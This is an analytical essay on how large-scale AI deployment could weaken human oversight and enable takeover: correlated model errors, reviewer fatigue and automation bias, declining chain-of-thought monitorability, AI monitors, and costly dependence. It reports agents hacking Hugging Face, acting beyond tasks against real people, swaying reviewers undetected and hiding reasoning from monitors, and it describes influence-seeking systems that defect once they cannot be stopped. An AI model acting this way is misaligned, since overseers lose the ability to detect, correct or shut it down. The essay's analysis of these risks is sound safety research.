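Copies of one model make very similar mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents were wrong on the same forecasting questions. For agents running the same model, the errors had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

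N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, so adding nine agents had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got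 wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the two models.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying because people will give the most responsibility to the most accurate models. Some of the similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar pattern in its simulated markets, which had no answer key. Two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to fail together than two weak models from the same company.

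The size of the effect depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Correlations among human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o was also already old when the paper appeared.

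*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of the majority vote's shortfall, though a vote that includes weaker models can score below the best model even without them.

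Different systems don't necessarily fail independently, and neither do programs written by different people. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with five coding agents and 23 models, which also produced substantial shared failures. It cites another study, of 12 models and 224 programming problems, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved results, but by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

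All of this evidence concerns mistakes about facts, forecasts and code. Takeover would require something more specific, such as many systems sharing a tendency to resist control. Copies of one model would almost certainly share such a tendency, because it would come from the training they have in common. Models from different companies may or may not share it, and their similar quiz answers are only weak evidence that they would.

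### Whether agents act together

Agents can fail at the same time without cooperating. A thousand agents that misread the same instruction may get in one another's way, while cooperating agents would adjust to one another and might divide up the work.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which studies simulated freight markets, cites two findings on how groups of models behave. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues found that interacting language models settled on shared conventions without anyone coordinating them. In 2026, Ballestero and colleagues had models play games in which a player could do better by choosing differently from the others. People adapted by varying their choices, but the models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

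The second result suggests that copies might coordinate without communicating. If a copy can expect the others to reason as it does, it can predict what they will do, and a monitor would find no messages to intercept. But the same similarity is a handicap whenever a plan needs copies to do different things, and the models in those games did badly at that. Circumstances can also break up a consensus. In the freight simulation, the agents began in extreme agreement, but how long it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

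Agents have also communicated in ways their developer didn't foresee, as OpenAI's agents did before they hacked Hugging Face. This shows that agents can work together beyond their permissions, at least on a task somebody gave them, but not that they share an aim of gaining power.

To protect one another, agents would have to go further and put another agent's survival ahead of their own instructions, for example by hiding its misconduct or interfering with its shutdown. Neither the experiments on conventions nor the games tested this. Karnofsky's argument requires even stronger cooperation, lasting for months and across many companies, among systems that people are using to watch for trouble.

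### Reasons scale may be less dangerous

Wide use also reveals faults sooner. If a fault affects one task in a million, a developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but it will probably appear within days in a popular product. Shared design then helps, because one correction can repair every copy. The developer still has to recognise the fault, and some faults may appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now tell tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until release.

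Developers learn best from failures that happen one at a time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to revolutions, in which people who have kept quiet for years start fighting once they see that others will join them. Systems that behaved well until they had a real chance of succeeding would give developers few failures to learn from. The comparison assumes systems that can plan over long periods and hide their intentions, so it is much less relevant to ordinary malfunctions.

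Copies of one model may also have conflicting aims. One might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, each with its own instructions and record of the conversation. In the prediction-market study, the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth. The errors of these "malicious" agents had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest agents running the same model, so instructions were enough to make copies work against each other. But a tendency that came from training could persist despite different instructions, so the buyer's copy and the seller's copy might disagree about the price and still both resist being switched off.

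In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. Raghavan co-wrote one of the papers that first raised the concern. The two discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues had simulated this outcome with 20 employers, each of which ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. But employers who judge well will also agree about weak applicants, so that gap overstates the harm.

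Even if Hedden and Raghavan are right about hiring, their conclusion may not carry over to takeover. People can measure the damage from a bad hiring system and replace the system, even if it makes mistakes for years first. If the danger is that all the copies fail at once and people can't reverse it, an algorithm that is better on average could still be the worse choice.

Rival systems might keep one another in check, but Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among companies and governments doesn't help if their AI systems would rather cooperate with each other than with people. Such cooperation depends on a shared interest that nobody has demonstrated. Systems with different goals might gain more by exposing a rival's plans, particularly if people rewarded them for it.

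For honest mistakes, there is direct evidence on how much a second model adds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent and 8.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this share only to 7.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 3.7%.

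Gorbett and colleagues then tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A deployer would therefore do better to measure which models catch each other's mistakes than to assume that using a different supplier is enough.

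## How human oversight can weaken as deployment grows

Wider deployment makes it harder for people to see what AI systems do, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Agents produce more work than anyone can read, reviewers become less accurate when nearly every alarm is false, and a fast system can do a lot while someone decides whether to step in. This raises the risk of takeover because a misaligned system would probably need many steps to gain control, and it would succeed only if people missed most of them or reacted too late.

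Companies still depend heavily on people to evaluate AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The study also found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. When agents work for hours on their own, people have far fewer natural points at which to check them.

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, divides oversight into three stages. Developers audit a model before deployment, monitor it during use and investigate incidents afterwards. Growth in deployment strains monitoring the most. Each additional copy of a model adds behaviour to monitor, while one audit can cover all the copies.

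### A thousand hours of review a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each takes 200 actions a day, for a total of two million. If people spent three minutes reviewing each action, the work would take 100,000 hours a day. The company would need 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts, which is more reviewers than agents. So the company has software flag the most suspicious 1%, and people look only at those. Reviewing those 20,000 actions still takes 1,000 hours a day, or 125 full-time reviewers.

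Suppose two of the day's actions are harmful. Even if the software flags both, only one flag in 10,000 is correct. A reviewer who checks 160 flags per shift would see a harmful action about once every 62 working days, or roughly every three months, and would be right to approve every other action flagged in that time.

These odds arise even though the software wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions, because there are a million harmless actions for every harmful one. The company could make the software less sensitive, so that it flagged only 0.1% of actions. Review would then take 100 hours a day, and one flag in 1,000 would be right if the software still flagged both harmful actions. But lowering its sensitivity makes it more likely to miss at least one of them.

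AISI faced this trade-off with a monitor that looks for models cheating during tests. Its researchers adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They still expect it to miss some cases, so they treat its counts as minimums.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could need about a third more reviewers.

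### What rare problems do to attention

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labeling items missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. In the example above, harmful actions make up 0.01% of the flags, a thousandth of that share. These experiments don't establish how much worse reviewers would do at that level, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

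In that experiment, combining several people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions, but not when targets were rarest. This is because a majority vote helps only when each reviewer catches more than half of the problems. If three reviewers each miss 30% of problems independently, a majority vote misses about 22%. If each misses 60%, the vote misses about 65%, and adding more reviewers raises that figure further.

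Tiredness may make matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the day's reviews add up. The reviewer's reliability r after ℓ reviews is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to classify, and varied how many went to the reviewer. The rest ran automatically.

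| Reviews before tiring (C) | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

Past a certain point, more review makes the system less safe, because reviewers spend attention on routine actions and have less left for dangerous ones. Turan calls this a modelling result. It follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, and the study had no human participants.

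One experiment gives some reason for caution about asking people for approval less often as a remedy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants write rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it should ask. They saw fewer requests to approve actions that went beyond the agent's task than participants in the other groups, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that ran under these rules, users had personally approved 133. The comparison isn't a direct test of fatigue, since the rule-writers saw only the requests their own rules sent them, and a longer experiment might have tired the other groups more. But it shows that people with few requests to consider can still approve actions that go beyond the agent's task.

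Approval is also weak evidence that the person agreed. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that software practitioners who approve request after request may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, without trusting the agent any more than before. Some people may not understand what they are approving. In 31 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

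People overseeing an AI system may not realise they have missed a problem. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct their confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises a study of 36 people, possibly the same one, in which participants missed such defects because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to reveal the particular fault.

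A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats them as suggestive. If the pattern holds, the reviewers in the example, who would go months between real problems, would probably have lost that extra care by the time the next problem appeared.

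### Automation bias

Reviewers often see an AI system's answer before forming a judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer and discount evidence against it. It particularly affects reviews of AI agents' work, because the reviewer usually starts from a finished result or a plan that looks reasonable.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy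 still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The product was fictional, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong this often. But the run of correct answers at the start is realistic. A reviewer who has seen an agent do good work for weeks has much more reason to trust it than these radiologists had after ten images.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable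 view of AI.

Other studies find little or no bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field. When experts doing realistic work did show bias, it was much weaker. Some of the effect may therefore come from participants who had no reason to try hard. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts doing familiar work and the effect was large.

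A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, and they didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, tests, treatment plans or the other areas examined. If the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have changed. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, which is the case that matters for oversight.

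The argument about growth also depends on overworked reviewers deferring more to AI, but the evidence for this is weak. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports that earlier research is inconclusive on whether workload and time pressure increase deference. The effect may depend on the task.

No remedy works everywhere. Explanations of the AI's answer don't reliably reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Bengio and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about making people think slowly and deliberately before they accept a suggestion, and about giving them accurate expectations of the system from the start, because early experience strongly shapes later behaviour. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether staff rely too much on AI. Mitchell,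 Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend adding deliberate friction to important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. All of these measures take time, so a company under pressure to move fast will be tempted to skip them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because people who use AI heavily can lose the skills they need to check it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if tired reviewers approve bad work, later models may learn to produce more of it.

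An AI system might also influence its reviewers. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). These tests measured capability, so they don't show that deployed systems try to influence people this way.

### Stopping a system in time

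A correct judgment is useful only if it comes soon enough. In the example, the company's agents together take about 23 actions a second, or more than 4,000 during a three-minute review. That delay is harmless if only one agent has the problem, because each agent acts only once every seven minutes, but not if they all share a fault.

Software with no AI or hidden aim can cause large losses before people react. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty code in 2012 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software had direct access to the market, and the firm's ordinary controls failed.

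A company can make agents wait for approval before they carry out a flagged action. Reviewers then don't have to rush to stop the action before it takes effect, which makes this the safer choice when an action can't be undone. But waiting slows the work, which is one reason users switch approvals off. A fast off switch, such as OpenAI's 35-second stop for research models, doesn't shorten the time people take to notice a problem and agree that it is serious.

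OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The intrusion went on for days, so detection and response failed as well as containment.

In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out AISI's commitments to tighten controls on internet access, reassess how it designs tests, and monitor them in real time. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing. AISI studies dangerous AI behaviour for a living and still had to strengthen its monitoring after an incident, and most deployers have much less expertise.

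### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AI systems are also becoming harder to understand. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One of the most useful kinds of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs.

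*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. This means a monitor can learn less from what they write.

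General progress in AI seems to be part of the reason oversight can weaken. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models that predicted text better after this stage could also reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's design also improved this unwritten reasoning. Later training with rewards, or on text that other models had produced, could give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

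If they are right, the problem is hard to avoid, because better pretraining is one of the main ways developers improve their models. A lab could train a model less well to keep it easier to monitor, but it would lose capability that its customers pay for, and competition would make that loss harder to accept.

OpenAI had earlier found that its models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that they got worse at it with more training after the first stage. But the later study found that such training can improve this ability, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues also call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can reason silently may not do so when it matters, and one that can control its written reasoning may have no reason to.

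More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's documentation for its model Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The documentation reports that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post argues that OpenAI has no promising replacement for monitoring written reasoning, though the company is investing more in other methods. AISI likewise says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

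### AI that reviews AI

People can't read everything AI systems produce, so developers increasingly have another AI system review it first. Using one frontier AI agent to monitor another is now typical, according to AISI. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its written reasoning, and it can block an action or pass it to a person.

Using AI to screen flags can greatly reduce the time people spend on review. Suppose the company in the example puts an AI reviewer between its 20,000 daily flags and its staff. The AI reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the harmful actions. People then receive about 200 flags a day, which take about ten hours to review, and roughly one in 110 is a real problem. Two people could handle them, and each would see a real problem almost every day. This eases the shortage of time and may also help reviewers stay attentive, since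 real problems are no longer so rare.

However, the AI reviewer dismisses one harmful action every five days, and no person sees it. Random checks would rarely catch these mistakes, since staff who reread 200 dismissed flags a day would find a harmful one about once every 16 months. The company would do better to test the reviewer on actions known to be harmful, as AISI did with its cheating monitor, though such tests can only include kinds of harm that someone has thought of. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the agents it watches, because even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

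Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of the argument assumed that people would oversee the model at least as well as they oversee human employees. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the safety case and doubted this assumption, because review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the amount of work AI produces and because people tend to check a system less as they come to trust it.

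AI systems may help to write the monitors, evaluation tools and logging software that people later use to oversee AI. Those tools would then no longer provide an independent check. A misaligned model could weaken them on purpose, or an ordinary model could do so by mistake. In either case, people relying on the tools would see fewer warnings and might conclude that the next model was safer.

The criticism shows that Google DeepMind had not justified its assumption about oversight, but not that the oversight would fail. The six reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't see its internal safeguards. But the circularity is no longer hypothetical in general, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, although Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how much of that code went into monitoring tools.

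When a developer uses AI to write the software that monitors its agents, the monitoring becomes less independent of AI. The developer could keep some independence by having people write and check the parts that everything else relies on, such as the software that records what agents do. That would be slow, but those parts are a small share of the code. Excluding AI from the work wouldn't guarantee better monitors, since human-written ones have faults too.

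### Whether AI tools can strengthen oversight

Some people argue instead that AI will make oversight better than people could manage alone. An AI monitor can read every action, doesn't lose focus after the first thousand, and costs far less than a human reviewer. If developers can add monitors as fast as they add agents, deployment can grow without weakening oversight.

Claude Code's automatic check did better than human approval in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's results on models' written reasoning show that AI monitors can use evidence that no human team could read in full. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes this kind of monitoring as effective for detecting misbehaviour in today's reasoning models, but warns that changes in training or continued scaling could undermine it.

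AI can also help people decide what to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites data from Anthropic showing that agents stop to check with their users more often as tasks become more complex. It also describes tools that let a person change a proposed action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests for approval could show whether an action is reversible, so that people can focus on those that can't be undone.

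Helping human judges is harder than replacing them when they tire. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with access to an AI system that was usually right but sometimes wrong, and found that it was difficult to give these people meaningful help. Anyone who supervises a good AI monitor is in the same position, and has fewer chances to practise disagreeing with the monitor as it improves.

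AI tools are likely to help most with ordinary mistakes, which are common enough for developers to measure how many a monitor catches. A system that concealed its aims would produce few examples to measure. To catch it, developers would depend more on monitors being able to see how models reason, and the latest tests suggest that monitors are losing this ability.

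## How dependence on AI can make it hard to take control back

Oversight helps only if people can act on what they find. A tax agency that can no longer collect revenue without its AI system may leave the system running even after auditors find a fault in it, because going months without revenue seems worse. This kind of passive loss of control could lead to takeover. People hand over each decision to save time or money, and eventually taking the decisions back becomes more expensive or disruptive than anyone would accept.

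### A firm that replaces its analysts

Going back to human labor can become more expensive the longer a firm relies on AI. For example, a hypothetical firm has 40 analysts, each paid $150,000 a year, and buys an AI system that can do most of their work. The system costs $1 million in the first year, after which the firm has kept ten analysts. The other 30 left only recently, and the old spreadsheets and procedures still work. In the fifth year, the system costs $2 million and only two analysts remain. The firm now does twice as much analysis, so it would need 80 people to do the work by hand, and its other software reads the AI system's output directly.

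| Cost of switching the system off | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training analysts | $0.6 million (30 people) | $3.9 million (78 people) |
| Rebuilding procedures and software | $0.4 million | $5 million |
| Business lost during the change | $3 million (3 months) | $36 million (18 months) |
| Total one-off cost | $4 million | about $45 million |
| Extra running cost in each later year | $3.5 million | $9.7 million |

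Suppose the firm discovers a fault that could cost it $100 million. Counting only the one-off costs, switching the system off in the first year is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 4%. By the fifth year, the chance has to be above 45%, so a warning that would have justified a shutdown early on may no longer justify one. Because the firm counts only its own losses, it will tolerate even more risk if the harm would fall on other people.

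The firm could protect itself by keeping a reserve of working analysts. Ten of them would cost $1.5 million a year in wages. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models this choice, also includes lost output. Practice keeps up people's skills, but output falls while they do a job that the AI system does better. A rival without a reserve could charge less, so competition discourages this precaution just as it discourages safety work in a race.

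If one firm can't do without its AI system, its customers can go elsewhere. Human control is in danger when power companies, banks, armies and ministries all become this dependent at once. Most firms were probably far from that point in 2026, given the light use that Yotzov and colleagues found.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) traced the problem to the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than crimes it prevented. Machine learning suits easily measured goals because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that improve the figure. Reported crime falls when there is less crime, but it also falls when people stop reporting it, and a powerful search will find ways to bring about both.

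Christiano expects people to notice such failures at first and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

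The second half of the post adds systems that seek influence and describes how dependence could turn a passive loss of control into an active one. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. It would cooperate as long as cooperation helped it gain influence. Once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, such a system would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also be bloodless, with military leaders giving an order and nothing happening.

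Preventing this would take a large and expensive effort to rely less on automation, and people might not make that effort without a clear warning. Christiano adds that if they handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would lead them to act.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't undo the change after delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them. The first reason would apply even if the AI workers were perfectly obedient.

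Christiano was describing what failure would look like, and didn't think it was the most likely outcome. In the comments under the post, he wrote that he expected people to solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the slow drift might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force.

### Companies that trade without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which no single person or system causes the disaster. Companies buy software to help managers, then find that it can replace those managers. Firms that automate more slowly fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without input from anyone outside it.

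The web is hard to challenge in court because it sells people plenty of cheap goods, and courts applying competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. In one version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

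Critch varies the details of his story to show that competition leads to much the same outcome regardless. Software may replace managers or engineers first, and banks may fall behind or automate themselves. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI system would therefore achieve little unless the competitive pressure on all companies also eased.

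The story is less clear about why the companies stop serving their owners. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which suggests that the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense from the start. If each system did what its shareholders wanted, some shareholders would presumably ask it to protect the water supply. Competition could still weaken the owners' control if every board saved time by telling its system to consult the board less often, but the boards would have to keep doing this after they could see where it was leading.

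### Selection for systems that spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution could push AI systems away from human interests whatever their designers intend. Natural selection needs only three conditions: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three, because companies adapt agents to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and successful designs attract imitators.

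Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it.

Selection would also favor agents that people find hard to remove. In Hendrycks's scenario, a company checks an agent's advertisements, finds nothing to correct for a long time, and stops checking. It then gives the agent vaguer instructions and eventually a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Agents that become embedded in power grids, financial systems or people's private lives are harder to switch off, so they last. This part of the argument is plausible even without deceptive AI, because products that customers can't easily stop using tend to survive.

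Selection can also favour good behaviour. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser Chrome, which displaced Internet Explorer because it worked better for users. An agent that stole from its owner would lose customers once they found out. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on harmful traits that buyers can't see or don't mind. He replies that a product can also spread by merely seeming useful, and this is more likely if human oversight is already weak.

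### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that institutions stay roughly on people's side partly because people act deliberately to keep them there, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and partly because institutions need people. An economy that runs on human labour, for example, can't let all its workers starve. This second protection is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived without it.

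In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Firms pay people, and what people buy influences what firms make. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and strikes would no longer give them leverage. Wages might give little warning of this, because in a simplified model in the paper, they rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete.

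States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by sources such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI systems for its police and army would need its citizens even less.

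The comparison has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still needs human officials and soldiers, and the argument is about states that wouldn't need them.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, an ideology could spread even while it destroyed the people who believed in it.

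Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. A government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

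The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control to AI. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate, a personal judgment, that there is a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

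This outcome may not require competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives it for a single AI system that has to protect human welfare but does worse by its own objective when humans override it. Such a system could rationally leave people with formal authority while their ability to use it declined. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the process for one person with an AI adviser. The adviser can only talk, but it gains control as the user stops questioning its answers. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but this could stop being true as the user's trust grew.

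### What happens to people's skills

How hard it is to stop using AI for a task depends partly on whether anyone can still do the work without it. The most discussed field evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

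The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the drop could have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to see how doctors could have come to depend on it.

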